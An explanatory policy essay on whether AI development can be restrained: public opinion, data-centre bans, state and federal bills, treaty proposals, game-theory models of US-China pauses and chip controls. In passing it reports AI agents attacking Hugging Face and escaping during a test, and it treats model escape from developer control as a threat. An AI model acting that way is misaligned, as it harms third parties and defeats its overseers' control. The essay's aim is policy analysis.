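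The evidence supports a narrower thesis than Mechanize's. If AI that can do most human work is feasible and highly profitable, somebody will probably build it eventually. This doesn't settle when it will arrive, who will build it or what protections will exist by then. Nor does it mean that machines will do every job, because a society can have AI capable of deciding court cases and still require human judges.

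### When restraint lasts

Six conditions help explain why some restraints held and others failed. They come from only a few cases, and none is enough on its own. For example, biological weapons had little military value for the United States, but the Soviet Union still wanted them.

The conditions most useful for restraining AI are the high cost of frontier training and the small number of companies that can make the necessary chips. The clearest obstacle to restraint is AI's military value.

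| Condition | Where it helped restraint | Where its absence hurt | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible violations | Nobody in Germany could run a power reactor in secret | Soviet weapons laboratories passed as civilian ones | Partly: a large data centre is visible, but the training inside it is not |
| Few suppliers | A few hundred biologists could pause recombinant DNA work | Many laboratories have the skills to edit embryos | Yes for advanced chips, no for open-weight models |
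| A substitute | Coal and gas could replace nuclear power | Nothing else matched nuclear weapons | Partly: tools can replace agents in some work, but not where speed or scale matters |
| Small military value | The United States gave up biological weapons | Several states built nuclear weapons | No |
| An agreed harm | Governments widely condemned human cloning | Scientists disagree about whether reflecting sunlight would do more harm than good | Not yet: developers and governments disagree about the danger and the remedy |
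| High entry cost | Most states that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, partly because of the expense | One start-up could release sulphur from balloons | Yes at the frontier, but the cost of matching an older model keeps falling |

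## Public opinion and national law

A government can force developers to hold back even if none of them would do so alone. Before that happens, enough people have to want a limit, care about it when they vote, and organise. Legislators then have to write and pass a bill, and officials have to enforce it. In the United States, opposition to data centres has gone much further through these steps than opposition to the models trained in them.

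| Step | Limits on data centres | Limits on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Most people in Ohio favour a temporary ban | Most Americans think AI is developing too fast |
| Weight in elections | A candidate campaigned on it and won a Senate seat | Little evidence that it decides votes |
| Campaigns | Local groups, some of them years old | Open letters, conferences and national campaign groups |
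| Bills and ballot measures | 41 local measures in November 2026 | Bills to ban superintelligence in Washington and London |
| Law | Bans and restrictions in dozens of towns | Duties to disclose or undergo audits in three states |
| Enforcement | Officials can refuse permission to build | Mostly fines |

### What people want and how much they care

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 people, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The share who said "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

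CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same month that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people but want to slow AI development rather than stop it.

Polls in 2025 found similar majorities. Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they preferred to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it quickly even if that means fewer rules; 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, polled 2,000 adults about AI that surpasses humans. Of these, 64% said that nobody should develop such AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. As a campaign group, the institute has a reason to word the question this way, because "until it is safe" makes a ban sound as if it has no drawbacks. None of these questions asked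 people to accept a specific drawback of waiting, such as a later cure for a disease.

It is harder to tell how many people would change their vote over AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents can call any number of things very important. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, almost no one mentioned computers or technology.

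Voters who do care have no obvious party to support. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. These voters also worry about different things. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. A law that kept a human driver in every truck might satisfy him without slowing frontier development.

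### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if they would not. More than 30,000 people signed, but no government imposed a pause and developers kept building. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own frontier AI company, xAI, a few months later.

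The institute's October 2025 statement instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. The prohibition had no end date, but the statement did not ask anyone to withdraw or stop training ordinary models. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

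A ban on superintelligence is easier to support than a ban on existing AI, because nobody would have to give up a product they already use. It is also harder to enforce, because officials would have to recognise superintelligence before a developer finished building it. The proposed six-month pause had a clearer starting point, but it would have ended whether or not anybody had made AI safer.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) wrote that the 2023 letter now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. They wrote this in a version dated June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By September, legislators in Washington and London had proposed banning superintelligence.

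### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one. Of these measures, 21 were in Ohio (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026), where Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres.

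Unlike most AI laws, these bans directly prevent construction. A one-gigawatt data centre would use 40 times as much power as the first four towns allow. But developers can build in other towns, and the more than 200 data centres already in Ohio can keep operating. At least some of Illinois's seven measures were non-binding advisory questions.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had been fighting these projects for years. Other residents complained about noise and data centres' use of land and water. A company could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power plant and using less water for cooling, and still train the same model, since most of the voters were not trying to stop superintelligence.

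Local bans will affect AI more if whole states copy them. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building data centres. Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate race in November after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", though voters had other reasons for their choice. Opposition to American nuclear power also began at single sites, such as Bodega Bay, and grew into a national movement. If opposition to data centres spreads in the same way, suitable sites will become scarcer and frontier training will cost more. This would slow careful and careless developers alike, and would not give any of them a reason to build tools rather than agents.

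### State laws on frontier models

The main state laws on frontier AI set out what developers must publish, report or let others check. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe these laws' terms.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
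| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

None of these duties caps how capable a model may be or how fast a developer may improve it. The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

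Disclosure can still restrain a developer. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them as long as they publish the new version and explain why. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safety measures fell behind.

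Vague promises in a framework are also harder to enforce, so a company that makes them faces less legal risk than one that makes clear promises. That same month The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

State legislatures have twice passed bills that went beyond disclosure and restricted the release of dangerous AI models, but neither restriction became law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which included a similar ban on release. Governor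 Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to one California had since enacted.

### Bills that would limit building

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

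The ban may cover much more than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's own summary, includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Superintelligence usually means something much more capable, so a court might decide that the ban applied to models already on sale. The new department would then have to supervise their destruction.

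The bill would put employees of leading AI companies out of work, but Cappelletti reports that several of them endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Sanders had also made the case for it to campaigners eight days earlier at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Its term ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse.

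In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a superintelligence ban proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The supporters are only about one in twenty members of the two houses, and a British bill rarely becomes law against the government's wishes.

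The government prefers existing regulators to deal with most AI at the point of use, according to a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A medical regulator can then keep an unsafe diagnostic program out of hospitals, but it has much less power over a developer whose agents escape during a test, before any customer has used them. Sobel also chairs a parliamentary committee that wants one regulator to cover AI from development to use, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

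Pressure on the British government continued in the autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as unable to agree on how far the rules should go. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported that Lake, a Welsh MP, planned to use the debate on 26 October to call for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement.

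Frontier developers have proposed limits as well. In the November essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. Three would let outsiders see what developers are doing, through risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the company. The other two would restrict development, through speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a way to pace the whole frontier. He rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable".

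### The economic case for a speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo offer a mathematical argument for limiting how fast a new technology spreads. People learn about the technology by using it, which reveals faults that nobody would find in a laboratory. They also learn by waiting, because some side effects take years to appear. If society can't undo the spread, wider use risks permanent harm, while waiting delays the benefits but keeps the option to stop.

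In their model, a regulator that controlled the technology itself would choose its scale *ℓ* in each period *t* to

maximise E[ Σ *β*^(*t*−1) × *V*(*μ*ₜ, *ℓ*ₜ) ], with *ℓ*ₜ never lower than *ℓ*ₜ₋₁

*μ*ₜ is the probability that the technology is beneficial, given what people have learned by period *t*. *V* is the expected benefit to society in that period minus the expected harm. *β* is a number below 1 that makes later benefits count for less, and E is the average over everything people might learn. Scale can't fall because the technology is irreversible.

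A small example shows why waiting can be worth more than it costs. Suppose a technology will be in use for at most two years. At full scale it brings $100 billion a year if it is safe and does $200 billion of harm a year if it is dangerous. Nobody can withdraw it once it has spread, but a year's wait will reveal which it is. Leaving out *β* for simplicity, the expected results are:

| Chance that it is dangerous | Scale up now | Wait a year, then decide |
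|---|---|---|
| 5% | $170 billion | $95 billion |
| 20% | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 30% | $20 billion | $70 billion |

Waiting is better if the chance of danger is above 20%. If the technology would last indefinitely and each year counted 5% less than the one before, waiting would be better at any chance above about 2.4%, because it would still give up one year of benefits, while a mistake would do harm forever.

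A company that bears only a tenth of the harm would scale up immediately. At a 30% chance of danger, it expects to gain $128 billion by doing so and $70 billion by waiting. Society can expect to do better if the company waits, so it has a reason to impose a limit.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as people learn more. The company may move more slowly without penalty but may not exceed the cap. They prove that this gives society the best worst-case result, even if the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or how little it cares about harm. The company is more eager than society to take risks, so if something it has learned makes even the company slow down, society would want it to slow down too.

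They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is the only such policy the regulator never has a reason to abandon halfway. That is useful, given how often developers have rewritten their own promises. But the proof assumes the regulator's aims stay the same, and an election can change them.

Delay could cause enormous losses, as Sytsma's estimate of the value of a year's head start for safe agents suggests. The harm can also be irreversible, because a patient who dies while a cure is delayed can't benefit from it later. If nobody learns anything during the extra year or uses it to improve safeguards, society gets nothing in return for these losses.

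Koh and Sanguanmoo model one company and a regulator that can see and control what the company does. They leave open where the speed limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. Governments would have to settle all three to write it into law. Amodei's proposed waiting period for using new models in research is easier to check, but unlike the adaptive cap, it would not change with what people learned during the wait.

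### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Six weeks before Amodei published his five principles, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, with much weaker limits than the principles. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and probably did far less than $1 billion of damage, so a clear warning of a similar attack might not have been enough to block a model.

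The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model. The court would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie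 Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome checks.

Hashim did find some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on AI that does AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the thresholds came from California law and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. He promised to revise the section on state laws and said the company was still working out whether its ideas about pacing could become legislation.

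Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wanted the government to be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards. By his account, the government had already done roughly this with Anthropic's Fable 5, but it had no proper procedure and seriously damaged relations with allies. Anthropic therefore had reason to fear arbitrary orders, as well as a commercial interest in making them difficult. Its draft bill would have protected the company from both good and bad uses of the power. Anthropic publicly asks for binding limits, but the draft is better evidence than the essay of what it would settle for.

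### Trump, Congress and campaign money

President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September 2026. He later said he didn't mind guardrails if they kept the United States ahead of China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The voluntary White House accord fits this position, because it lets him ask companies to be careful without giving officials the power to stop them.

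Trump has also tried to limit the states' power to regulate AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. Both parties were therefore prepared to protect state regulation, even though they could not agree on federal rules.

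AI companies and investors have spent heavily to influence who writes those rules. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, donated early on, fifteen months before he and Altman proposed limits on superintelligence. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

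Campaign money probably has the most influence on questions that few voters follow. Many people notice when their electricity bill rises, but hardly anyone has an opinion on who should license an AI auditor. This helps explain why the industry lost in small towns while limits on frontier models disappeared from state laws. A serious accident could change this quickly, as Chernobyl and Fukushima did for nuclear power. Without one, Congress is more likely to require audits and incident reports than to limit how fast companies develop AI.

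Even a majority in Congress might not be enough to pass a stricter law, because Trump could veto it and overriding him would require two-thirds of each house. His main reason for refusing to slow down is competition with China, which fewer than half of Americans in the September poll called extremely or very important. A law that binds only American companies would not remove that reason.

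## Agreements between rival states

If a government refuses to limit AI because it fears falling behind China, a treaty that also bound China could remove that reason. But a government will keep a treaty only if it expects to lose by breaking it. That depends on how dangerous it thinks advanced AI is and whether it thinks its rival would catch it cheating.

### Two tables for the same choice

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two rival countries that each choose whether to pause frontier AI development or race ahead. Each values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at another 4, and they share control equally if both pause or both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything they value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race.

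A country that races alone can expect 80% × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2. If both pause, each can expect 90% × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's result and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B pauses (3.2 instead of 2.5) or races (1.0 instead of 0.6). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each if both had paused.

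Now suppose both governments believe that racing carries a 50% chance of catastrophe, whether one country does it or both. Gan's formulas then give different results:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.3, 1.7 |
| A races | 1.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7 |

A country now prefers to pause if it is sure its rival will pause, but to race if it expects its rival to race. It is therefore stable for both countries to pause or for both to race. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare.

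With these values, the first pattern gives way to the second once governments put the chance of catastrophe above 34%. Above 70%, a country would pause even if its rival raced. Between those figures, the more likely a government thinks a catastrophe is, the less sure it has to be that its rival will pause. At 40% it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do so, and at 50% one-third is enough. The exact percentages mean little, because Gan has no evidence of how much governments value control. But both governments have to be afraid, because if only one is, it will expect the other to race and will race as well.

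Inspections can help even if nobody becomes more afraid. Suppose a country in the first table resumes its own programme if it catches its rival cheating in time, which leaves the cheater with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of being caught is 32%, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as keeping the agreement, and any higher chance makes it worth less.

### What a treaty would have to control

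In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead and every other country to join. They want a halt that could last for decades. Their draft has four main technical parts.

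| Part | Rule | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | No training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations; runs above 10^22 need approval and monitoring | Stop developers from getting more capable models by using more compute |
| Monitored data centres | No more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites | Prevent secret training runs |
| Chip tracking | Governments find existing chips and follow new ones from the factory | Keep chips from reaching unmonitored sites |
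| Research limits | No research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide | Keep better methods from making small training runs dangerous |

The training limit is very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the limit allows. People could go on using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but nobody could train a new general model even as large as DeepSeek-R1.

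Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week and the threshold for a ban in about two years. A single hidden cluster of this size would therefore be slow, but linking hundreds of them would be much faster, which is one reason the draft also restricts research on training across scattered sites.

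Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a compute limit would fail without research restrictions. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling about threefold a year, after three years a training run at the legal limit would match a run 27 times as large that used methods from three years earlier. The larger run would use about as much compute as outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4.

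Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, so the draft relies on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant research, though AI now does part of it too.

The coalition would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that refuse to join or openly break the rules, and could go as far as disrupting a project. The proposal acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections might leak secrets and that everyone would forgo some benefits of AI. It also says that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. The draft is therefore more useful as a list of what a lasting halt would require than as a forecast.

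### How a pause wears out

A treaty that stops AI research but lets chip factories keep working becomes easier to break every month. Gan models this with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower does some research of its own but gets 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader. It learns less as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months, not six, to catch up with a leader that had stopped completely.

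Gan calls the time a country has to answer a secret advance its response window. For the leader, this is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. In the main example, restarting takes no time and total compute doubles every six months during the pause. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has more compute and catches up sooner, even though neither side's AI has improved in the meantime.

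| Month in which the follower starts to cheat | Months it needs to catch up | Would both countries still pay for enough inspection? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | No |

The last column comes from comparing what inspections cost with what they are worth. If inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they do so within a window of *w* months is

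1 − e^(−*mw*)

That chance has to reach 32% to deter cheating, so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race, and monitoring at rate *m* reduces that gain by 27 × *m*, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two limits are equal when *w* is 6.9 months, which the shrinking catch-up time reaches in month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than accept the monitoring required.

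The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement stays workable until month 31.8, but if they cost twice as much, it can't start. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, which makes a joint pause safer and so more valuable, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two would never reach an agreement at the original inspection price.

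Gan proposes this as a test for Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo leads the research group. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The project's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls the treaty "basically just an arms control deal".

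Plan A's pause lasts five years, whereas Gan's main example lasts three. Gan did not calculate a five-year case, but did try a six-year pause with slower AI progress, in which the agreement stopped being workable in month 19, or month 28 with shared safety research. On these assumptions, Plan A's pause would stop being workable before it was half over. The obvious remedy is to limit new chips as well, because the window for agreement shrinks only while compute grows.

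Two of the model's assumptions make these dates less reliable than they look. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the simulation the leader still reaches the final level first after it restarts. The main example also assumes a milder danger than the scenario it is based on. With the scenario's own figures, a race begun at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. The agreement works only from month 6 to month 10. A government must fear a race enough to want a treaty but still be willing to race if its rival cheats.

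### What governments may be unable to undo

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft (and is not the Barnett of Mechanize), asks in *The Closing Window* (2026) whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. He groups the ways they could lose that ability into four kinds: they lose track of the chips, training limits stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible.

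He considers some of these reversible. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, and governments might, with great difficulty, find chips that have spread to hidden sites. But he thinks the discovery of a better training method or the creation of a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so nobody could prove to a rival that every copy was gone.

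The fall in the compute needed for a given capability is the trend that matters most for a treaty, and the hardest to measure. Barnett cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, 16 chips could train an equally capable one in the same time after about eight years at the slow rate, or about two years at the fast rate. The MIRI draft would leave a cluster of 16 chips unmonitored.

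Other trends support the same conclusion: more chips are reaching smaller countries, researchers are publishing better ways to split training between sites, and companies are racing to automate AI research. Barnett expects no clear warning before a point of no return, so he wants governments to start with cheap steps that don't halt AI development, such as locating chips, keeping chip production concentrated and developing ways to tell what a chip is doing. His ratings of what is reversible are judgements rather than measurements, but these steps would be useful even for a much milder treaty.

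### A hotline and a week of speeches

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country had to give up anything it was known to want. Official talks on AI had stopped after a single meeting in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) attributes the change of mood that month to alarm in both capitals over Anthropic's Mythos model.

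At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither side had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

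A hotline could keep one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. It is much less useful for detecting cheating, because a government secretly training a model won't disclose it. Regular talks may still matter if the second table describes the two countries' situation, where each has to judge whether the other is willing to pause.

World leaders went further in speeches at the United Nations that same week. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) lists a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must remain under human control, and a call by Secretary-General António Guterres for "responsible pacing". Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The 22 countries' declaration cannot make up for his refusal, because most frontier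 developers are American.

### Controlling chips without an agreement

The United States has acted more forcefully on its own. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, though it has sometimes loosened these controls. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue.

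Export controls slow a rival without its consent, so they can give a leader more time to pause. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for limits on hardware, adds 1.3 months to the time the follower needs to catch a halted leader. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. Better protection against theft and imitation might therefore give the leader more time than tighter chip controls would.

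But an agreement that freezes the follower in a weak position gives it little reason to stay. Gan's agreement would last almost 19 months if the leader could expect half of the control in an open race, but less than 3 months if it could expect 60%. Chip controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more curbs will only make the country's companies more self-sufficient. A second supply chain would make it harder to track every chip from the factory, so the controls that preserve America's lead could make a later treaty harder to verify.

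### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 members make decisions by consensus. In 1995 its members banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Scher and colleagues cite that ban as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology early.

The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states had wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reported that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which might not be binding. JURIST's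 *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well as Russia.

The other states could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Finland, which helped lead September's declaration on human control, left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because it felt threatened by Russia. A treaty among willing states can discourage a weapon that most armies can do without, but it would not slow frontier AI if the countries that build it did not join.

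Autonomous weapons may in one respect be harder to limit by agreement than superintelligence. A drone that picks its own targets is useful to an army that is fighting now, and few generals think it will destroy their own country. The choice therefore looks like the first payoff table, where neither side fears the technology enough to stop.

### What the Cold War precedents can support

The argument that rivals will never agree to restrain AI begins with AI's military value. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) also lists disagreement between the United States and China about whether the United Nations should oversee AI among the obstacles. Inspections are another problem, because an inspector who can confirm that a military data centre isn't training a forbidden model may learn a lot about what it is doing. Gan's monitoring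 cost covers only resources, not this loss of secrecy.

The United States and the Soviet Union made agreements despite their distrust of each other, often after a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. They agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. The ban covered tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

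The Soviet Union secretly broke the biological weapons treaty, but it later accepted more intrusive checks under the START treaty of 1991, which let Americans inspect its missile sites. Missiles are large, and relatively few factories make them. Advanced AI chips also come from relatively few factories, but trained models are software and don't come from factories at all. The first quick agreement on AI is therefore more likely to cover what outsiders can already see, such as the location and size of large data centres, than the research inside them.

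The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals only after they had built thousands of warheads and everyone had seen what a nuclear bomb could do to a city. A limit on superintelligence would have to come before anyone had built it, while people still disagreed about the danger. A serious AI accident might end that disagreement, but after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed only to a hotline.

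The first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles came in 1972, almost nine years after the Cold War hotline was set up. At the same pace, limits on AI would arrive in 2035, the year Plan A's pause begins. By then, even at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only about five chips.

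## Who could build autonomous systems regardless

As training gets cheaper, a treaty has to restrain more and more people, and the determined-actor claim holds that sooner or later one of them will refuse. Suppose *n* actors could each build a forbidden system, and each has an independent probability *p* of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, the chance is 40% for 10 actors and 64% for 20. If each of the 10 has a 5% chance every year, the combined chance reaches 92% after five years.

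None of these actors has to be reckless to build an autonomous system. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg considered well-meaning people who each estimate whether a project would do more good than harm. Their estimates contain errors, and anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. The most optimistic person, who has often made the largest error, therefore decides for everyone.

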